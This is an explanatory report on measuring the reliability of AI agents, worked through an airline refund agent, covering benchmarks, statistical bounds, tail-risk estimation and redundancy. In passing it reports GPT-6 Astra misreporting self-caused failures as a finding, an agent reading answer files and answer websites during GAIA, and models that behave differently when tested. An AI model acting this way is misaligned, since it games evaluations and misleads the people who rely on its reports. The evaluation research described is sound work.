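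The overall score excludes safety because averaging it in could hide rare disasters. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of its tasks, yet its safety score is 0.77. Averaging safety with the other three dimensions would have raised that agent's overall score from 0.69 to 0.71. The researchers instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere can't make up for a decline in it. Newer models broke far fewer rules on tau-bench, but the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which is the refund agent's main risk.

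### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in its solution from 0 to 100. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. To score calibration, the researchers grouped the tasks by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, averaged the gaps with more weight on larger groups, and subtracted the result from 1. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but every agent was still overconfident on tau-bench.

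The airline also needs an agent with good discrimination, meaning one that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't tell which tenth of its decisions to check. The researchers measured discrimination as the share of all success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Chance would give 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. On tau-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at picking out the successes, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The airline probably can't use the agent's confidence to decide which refunds to check, and would do better to choose them by amount or type of booking.

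Newer models also guess a lot. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on many topics. On questions they could not answer correctly, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time instead of declining, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed 55% of the time, both at maximum effort. Astra was also second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly, so a model can score high on accuracy and still often guess when it should decline. A buyer who compares models by their overall rank could easily miss this. The company's main index gives correct answers on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding false ones a weight of 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

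The refund agent can look up most of what it needs, so these percentages don't directly measure how often it will get refunds wrong. The risk is greatest when a search returns nothing, because a model that tends to guess may then make up a plausible fare rule. The airline should include such requests in its tests.

### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base for conclusions about agents in general. Each of the 26 airline tasks makes up almost 4% of that benchmark, so it is far too coarse to measure the airline's rarer failures. The researchers used one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one could change the results, for example by checking every payment before sending it. GPT-4o judged whether an agent had broken a rule and how badly, so its mistakes affect the safety scores. The study also predates the strongest current models,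 including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

A deeper objection is that agents will become reliable anyway once they are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that always succeeds is also consistent, but they reply that present agents are far from that point, and that of two equally accurate agents, one can still be predictable and the other erratic. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also considered a straight-line projection of the trend, which has agents reaching perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe it, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

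The objection is partly right about the airline's first target. An agent that gets 99.5% of requests right cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.98, whichever requests it fails on. If the agent is that accurate and its failures are $200 mistakes that can be corrected, the airline could look mainly at average accuracy. Average accuracy isn't enough for the other two targets, because an agent can be 99.5% accurate and still leak customers' data in some of the requests it gets wrong.

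Critics might also object that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that can try several routes may get past an obstacle that stops a rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can drop or reweight any metric that doesn't suit the job. This is reasonable, but it means the overall score means different things for different jobs. For refunds, the airline wants identical claims to get identical decisions, but it needn't care whether the agent reads the fare rules before or after the flight status. The identity check does have to come before the payment, and a fixed rule in the scaffold would ensure that better than a high average score for consistent ordering.

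### The operational profile

The effect of the operational profile on an agent's failure rate is easy to calculate. If requests of type i make up a share wᵢ of the traffic, and the agent fails on a fraction fᵢ of them, then

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

A benchmark also has such shares, but its makers chose them, usually for variety or difficulty. The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects a single agent's results.

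| Type of request | Agent succeeds | Share in a benchmark | Share on a normal day | Share after a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refund | 99% | 33.3% | 80% | 30% |
| Change of flight | 95% | 33.3% | 19% | 60% |
| Group booking | 80% | 33.3% | 1% | 10% |
| **Overall success** | | **91.3%** | **98.05%** | **94.7%** |

The agent is the same in every column, but its error rate changes. The rate is lower on a normal day at this airline than on the benchmark. Results from a normal day would still underestimate the agent's mistakes after a storm, when it would make 106 in 2,000 requests instead of 39.

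Averages of many benchmarks have the same weakness. Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmark results into an index of capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the whole index by 166 to 164 but lost on software engineering by 164 to 167. A company choosing a programming agent by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

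Epoch AI has also graded models on tasks from its own work, using the standard it expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met that standard, not even the two at the top of the index. A high rank on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can do a particular company's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, while real work also includes judgment that is hard to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmarks. In one of the paper's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it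 was testing. The leading models in these October tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a person would still have to find and fix each mistake.

The classical definition of reliability requires a profile, a fixed mix of demands from which to calculate a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a general-purpose agent has no such profile, because it may meet web pages, tools and instructions that no one listed when designing it. They offer their metrics as a first step towards meeting the classical definition, not as a replacement for it.

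The refund agent's job is narrow enough for the airline to approximate its profile of requests reasonably well. The airline can draw a random sample of last year's requests and replay each one several times in a copy of its booking system. It should also draw separate samples from storm weeks and from rare types of request, then weight the results by how common those requests are. The profile will need updating, because customers may write differently to an agent than they did to clerks, and some will learn which phrases get a refund.

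### When the test is wrong

Of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, 24 had wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Every agent was significantly more accurate on the sound tasks, and calibration improved most noticeably among the reliability measures. An agent that solves a task and is confident that it did looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so some of the overconfidence in older results came from grading errors.

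Errors can also favour the agent. In GAIA, the researchers found that the agent had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and that file names revealed which benchmark it was taking. In many cases it went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers fixed these problems before the June version. The agent had also failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked a piece of software, and these failures had counted against the models.

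Problems with benchmarks are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks and graded one as verified, three as flawed, and four as having too little information for a verdict. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience.

Errors in the answer keys matter more when the target is stricter. If 1% of the airline's answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to fail once in 100 requests, which is twice as often as the first target allows. Experienced clerks should recheck every request where the agent and the key disagree. They should also recheck a sample of those where the two agree, because an agent and a clerk can misread the same fare rule in the same way.

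## Why testing alone cannot show that a failure is very rare

Suppose the airline corrects its answer keys, replays 600 past requests and finds no mistakes. The agent may still fail sometimes. If it fails on average once in 1,000 requests, it has a 55% chance of handling 600 without a failure. But the airline can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

If the agent fails on each request with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out therefore satisfies

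(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: after n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. For the refund agent's three targets, it gives these results:

| Failure | Permitted rate | Clean runs needed | Equivalent traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
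| Wrong refund decision | 1 in 200 | 600 | 7 hours |
| Data leak | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 days |
| Mass cancellation | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 41 years |

The airline can easily run the test for wrong refunds, and it could just about run the one for data leaks. The test for mass cancellations would take 41 years, which is too long to wait.

An agent also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. One that is wrong on average exactly once in 200 requests has only a 5% chance of handling 600 without a mistake, and one that is wrong once in 2,000 will fail the test about a quarter of the time. If the airline allows one mistake, the bound becomes about 4.7/n and the test needs about 950 requests.

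### Four assumptions that agents break

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, the inputs are realistic, the grader detects every failure and the system stays the same.

Repeated runs of the same request may not be independent. The airline might run each of 100 past requests six times, for a total of 600 runs. But if the agent always fails on a particular 1% of requests, there is a 37% chance that none of those is among the 100, however often the airline repeats them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who does not assume independence and holds the most cautious beliefs that her evidence allows. If that evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can eventually lower her confidence. One possible explanation is that a long streak of successes could also come from a system whose results tend to repeat.

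**Realistic inputs.** A model that rarely fails on one wording of a request may fail often on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the models under test. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering the original harmfully, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording.

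The 3/n bound on the failure rate assumes that the grader detects every failure. A grader that checks only the final state of the booking database will catch a wrong refund, but not an email that shows one customer another's itinerary. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The records also need to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied a safety monitor that can either intervene needlessly or miss a real danger. It found that records that don't separate these two failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

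A test result applies only while the system stays unchanged. If the airline changes models every six months, a 150-day test for data leaks will finish about a month before the model is replaced. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes four successive versions of a customer-service agent at the Brazilian bank Nubank. The versions used three different models, and the bank also changed the agent's instructions and tools.

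### The classical results

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

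Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

Reliability normally improves slowly during testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports on a command and control system whose average time to failure grew less than fourfold while its total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones, and there can be a great many of these. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years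 of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system will run for a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. If the refund agent goes 150 days without leaking data, such an observer should think there is an even chance of a leak in the next 150 days. This is compatible with the rule of three, because a rate of one in 100,000 would mean three leaks on average in the next 300,000 requests. Someone may well expect better odds of avoiding a leak, but they need a reason other than the test.

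### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian inference can include such reasons. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates these probabilities using the results. But she rarely has grounds for a complete set of probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that she can defend, and uses the set of probabilities consistent with them that gives the lowest confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls this set the "worst case" prior.

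For example, suppose the airline's assessor is 90% sure that the agent has no fault that could leak data. In the worst case, any fault that does exist makes the agent leak slightly more often than the permitted rate b, because such a fault is the hardest to detect among those that break the target. After n clean requests, her confidence that the agent meets the target is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − b)^n).

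With b at one in 100,000, this reaches 95% after about 75,000 requests, or 37 days of traffic instead of 150. But if she starts out only 50% sure, she needs about 294,000 requests, so the test is hardly any shorter, and if she is already 95% sure, she needs no test.

She needs less testing because of her initial belief, so she has to justify that belief. She might be able to do so for a short rule in the scaffold that a programmer can check line by line. Doing so for a language model is much harder because there is no complete specification to check it against. A supplier's good record helps only modestly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n out of n earlier products succeeded, the next one has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding, again for someone with no prior opinion. After ten successful agents, the eleventh would still have a one-in-twelve chance of not succeeding.

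A test can also take longer if the assessor makes cautious assumptions before it begins. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered an assessor who wants to establish a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands without failure. If she starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely, she needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If she instead assigns probabilities only to three broad ranges of failure probability and assumes the worst within each, she needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges. A single failure raises this to between 52,000 and 63,000. With some choices of ranges, no number of later successes can make up for one failure.

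### Testing dangerous cases on purpose

The airline can also concentrate its tests on the requests where failures are most likely. Suppose that only requests about several bookings can lead to a mass cancellation, and that these are one request in 1,000. The agent then meets the overall target of one in 10 million if it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Showing this takes 30,000 clean runs instead of 30 million. However, the airline has to be right that other requests are safe. If they carry a risk of even one in 5 million, the agent will exceed its target, and the 30,000 runs won't reveal the problem because they don't include those requests.

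Angell and colleagues apply a related method, importance sampling, to a model's answers instead of its inputs. Safety tests can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. In their tests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it answered each one once, with randomness turned off. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

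To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, the researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from this unsafe version and corrected for the change by weighting each harmful answer. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated probability is the total of these fractions divided by the number of samples. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

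The method is harder to apply to the refund agent. It requires access to the model's weights (the numbers set in training), which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. Angell and colleagues tested it on fairly small models that gave single answers, and they used an automated judge, which can make mistakes, to decide which answers were harmful. They outline how to extend the method to longer conversations, but this would also require a realistic model of the user.

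### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test can also provide information about failures that never occur in it. One request might make the agent fail once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a million, although both succeed when the airline tries them once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most failure-prone requests in a small sample to forecast how bad the worst request in a much larger set will be. With a sample of 1,000 requests, the method works like this:

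1. Estimate the probability p that the model fails on each request.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for requests that are more likely to cause a failure.
3. Take the ten highest scores. One request in 1,000 reaches the highest of these, and one in 100 reaches the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. Extend it to find the score that one request in 100,000 would reach, and convert that score back into a probability.

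The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions take one of a few standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the shape that gives a straight line.

A test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure probability of any request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, forecast too low 72% of the time.

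To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues judged whole answers instead. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the rest. The predictions were good, but this extrapolation was far shorter than a hundredfold one.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and always to requests of the same kind as those in the sample. The airline would have to extrapolate by the full 1,000, from 10,000 test requests to the 10 million in its target for mass cancellations. If its estimate of the failure rate were ten times too low, an event it expected once in 14 years would happen about every 16 months. Extending a straight line through the worst ordinary requests would also not predict a failure with a separate cause, such as an update that garbles a tool's description. The method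 is probably more useful for showing that an agent is too risky than for showing that it is safe enough.

### Running the agent in simulation

A good objection to these estimates of years is that an agent, unlike an aircraft, can run in thousands of copies at once, with simulated customers and a copy of the booking system. If a simulated request takes one minute and costs five cents (both invented figures), 10,000 copies could handle 30 million requests in 50 hours for $1.5 million. Butler and Finelli conceded that some systems can be tested much faster than they run in use. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing to meet their one-in-a-billion requirement. They set such systems aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second.

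Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though others often credited them with one. They accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but argued that as tests get longer, the main doubt becomes whether the test software and the method of judging the answers can be trusted.

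To trust a simulated test of the refund agent, the airline would have to know that the simulation includes even requests as rare as one in a million. Suppose one real customer in a million asks for something that no simulated customer asks for, and the agent responds to one in five of these requests with a mass cancellation. The real rate of mass cancellations is then one in 5 million, twice the permitted rate, yet all 30 million simulated requests could succeed. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them.

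Simulations can still be accurate enough for less demanding purposes. At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of the agent. The versions' average scores in simulation correlated strongly with their scores in real use, though four versions is a small sample. The bank then used over 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model, which increased the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points in a live trial. But the tools in the simulation returned invented results, so the simulation didn't test the bank's real systems. An airline that copied this design could miss a payment tool that times out after the payment has gone through.

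OpenAI tested whether simulation can predict actual failure rates (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release, using about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Most forecasts were within two to five times the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of a behaviour per 100,000, when the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, a 21-fold error.

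Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools that behaved differently in the simulation. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers may be able to build better copies of the tools. But the refund agent makes about 20 tool calls per request, which gives it many chances to fail in ways that a poor copy would hide. The study was also designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of cases, or one in 33,000. The airline's target is three times as strict for data leaks and 300 times as strict for mass cancellations.

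Developers of self-driving cars have relied on simulation for longer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reported in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously and simulated more than 10 billion. They still warned that showing a sufficiently low failure rate might take more failure-free operation than is feasible.

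Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper suggests a more practical option, designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its test results. A plant that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, the airline can rely on the scaffold's cancellation limit to guard against mass cancellations.

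## Long tasks, backup components and failures that happen together

A refund request can go wrong at any of its 20 or so tool calls. If each call is right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the request, the chance that the whole request goes right is

0.99^20 = 0.82.

Engineers call this a series system, because it works only if every part works, like the links of a chain. An agent that gets 99 calls in 100 right would fail almost one customer in five. The airline's first target allows one wrong decision in 200 requests, so the failure rate q of each call has to satisfy

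(1 − q)^20 = 0.995.

This gives q = 0.00025, or one failure in about 4,000 calls.

### When step failures don't simply multiply

The series calculation treats every mistake as final, but an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If the refund agent makes a mistake on 1% of calls and repairs nine in ten of them, only one call in 1,000 leaves a lasting mistake, and 98% of requests succeed. To meet the 99.5% target with the same 1% mistake rate, it would have to repair 39 mistakes in 40.

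Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares transcripts of failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and a later model. The later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed. But an agent can only repair the mistakes it notices, and some mistakes, such as sending a refund to a thief, can't be undone.

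The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over requests. Suppose 90% of requests are easy, with one bad call in 1,000, and the other 10% are hard, with 91 bad calls in 1,000. The average is still one bad call in 100. But the success rate is now

0.9 × 0.999^20 + 0.1 × 0.909^20 = 0.90,

instead of 0.82, because many of the mistakes fall on requests that had already failed. An airline that knows only its average failure rate per call can't work out how many customers get a wrong answer. It has to count whole requests.

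### The half-life model

Tool calls are an awkward unit for comparing tasks, since one agent may need five calls where another needs 20. The philosopher Toby Ord instead measured a task by how long a person would take to do it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. It is the same rule as for radioactive decay, so each agent has a half-life T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For a task of length t,

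success probability = 2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task that the agent can do with a required success probability p is

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | T |
| 80% | about T/3 |
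| 90% | about T/7 |
| 99% | about T/70 |
| 99.9% | about T/700 |

For the airline's 99.5%, the longest task an agent can take on is T/138, where T is its half-life. If a clerk would need ten minutes for a typical request (another invented figure), the agent needs a half-life of about 23 hours on this kind of work. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of two hours would get about 6% of ten-minute jobs wrong, even though its half-life is twelve times the length of the job.

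Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one fails the whole task. If this is right, agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In the same data, human success fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict 6% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord cautioned that this might only reflect a mix of stronger and weaker people.

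### METR's time horizons

The data came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

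OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), whereas the half-life model would have predicted 44 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar gap in other AI models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where the half-life model predicts about three times.

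Models have since become too capable for METR's existing tasks, and by May 2026 it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If a 40-hour week is the 50% horizon and the old ratio still applies, the 80% horizon would be roughly 7 to 10 hours.

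These lengths are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Horizons in ordinary work may also be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. For September 2026, the benchmarks gave an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is rough, partly because some real tasks are impossible. If more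 than a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length. But an airline's requests include impossible ones too, so the internal figures are still a useful warning.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The airline therefore has to measure its own agent on its own requests.

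### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. As Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts, Ord concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. Fergus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

success probability = e^(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls over time. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

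For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard makes high reliability harder to achieve, because more of the failures come early and even short tasks carry a substantial risk. The rule that the 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon is therefore probably optimistic. With κ at 0.9, the fraction is about 1/110, and with κ at 0.6 it is less than a thousandth.

Zhao proved that a curve of this shape can also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, so the curve doesn't show that an agent gets safer as it works. Among short tasks, the hard ones account for most failures. Among long tasks, the agent already fails nearly all the hard ones, so making them longer still adds few new failures. The average curve flattens even though no single task becomes less risky. One success rate per task length can't distinguish between these explanations, however precisely METR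 measures it.

If the agent fails because some requests are hard, the airline can send those requests to clerks, but if every minute of work carries the same risk, it has to shorten the work. METR's repeated runs suggest that hard tasks account for many of the failures. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

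The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours.

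Zhao also tested whether the same step gets harder when it is part of a longer task. The tasks were chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. Each of 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a larger drop, 31.5 percentage points, on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain. The largest single cause in both models was the longer list of numbers in the prompt.

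When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large model with tools. But the remedy is easy to try. The airline's scaffold could start a new context halfway through a long request, copying the facts from the booking system rather than the agent's own notes.

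### Voting on each step

Redundancy means having more components than the job strictly needs, so that the system survives the failure of one. For an agent, the cheapest form is to ask the model the same question several times and take a vote. One effective rule is to keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead. If the model is right with probability p each time, the answers are independent, and there is only one wrong answer to choose from, the wrong answer wins with probability

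1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

The erratic agent from the earlier comparison has a 10% chance of getting any request wrong. If it answers each refund request repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, it is wrong once in 730 requests, which comfortably meets the airline's first target. Voting doesn't help the predictable agent, because that agent fails on the same requests every time. Where a model is right only 40% of the time, the same voting rule raises the error rate from 60% to 77%.

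*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would have essentially no chance of finishing. The paper's system, MAKER, used each model call for a single move and accepted a move once it had a three-vote lead. It made all the moves without an error.

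According to the formula, if one in 1,000 answers is wrong, the wrong move wins a vote about once in a billion, so a million votes carry only a 0.1% risk of any mistake. The real errors were not perfectly independent. A few moves needed many more rounds of voting, which suggests that the model repeatedly made errors in those positions, but not often enough for the wrong move to win. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, attributes the result to the same combination of tiny steps and cross-checking. Its theoretical model doesn't cover systems in which agents debate each other, because their messages can be persuasive but wrong.

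Few real tasks divide this way. In the puzzle, each move depends only on the current position and a known strategy, and exactly one move is right. The designers also knew every step in advance. METR contrasts this with a long task such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, and two good emails to the same customer will rarely match word for word.

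The airline can still use voting for part of the job, such as deciding whether a fare is refundable. That question has a definite answer, and the model can answer it many times without affecting anyone. The scaffold should run the vote before the payment.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The weakness of a vote among copies of one model is that the copies share their faults. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together. Two pumps, for example, may share a power supply, a badly trained mechanic or a flooded basement. In the same way, two runs of a refund agent share the model, the prompt, the tools and the booking record.

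If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of METR's tasks where it had mixed results, its overall failure rate would be one half. But after one failed run, a second run at the same task would fail five times in six. Zhao notes that across METR's data, all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

Software engineers tried to avoid shared faults with N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but it was expensive and remained mostly in safety-critical work. Now that language models write code cheaply, people have begun to experiment with it again.

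The case for N versions depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions were extremely reliable individually. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

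Programmers don't have to copy from each other for this to happen. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of these and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs, so independence would predict a joint failure once in a million. But the actual rate is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000,

which is 100 times higher.

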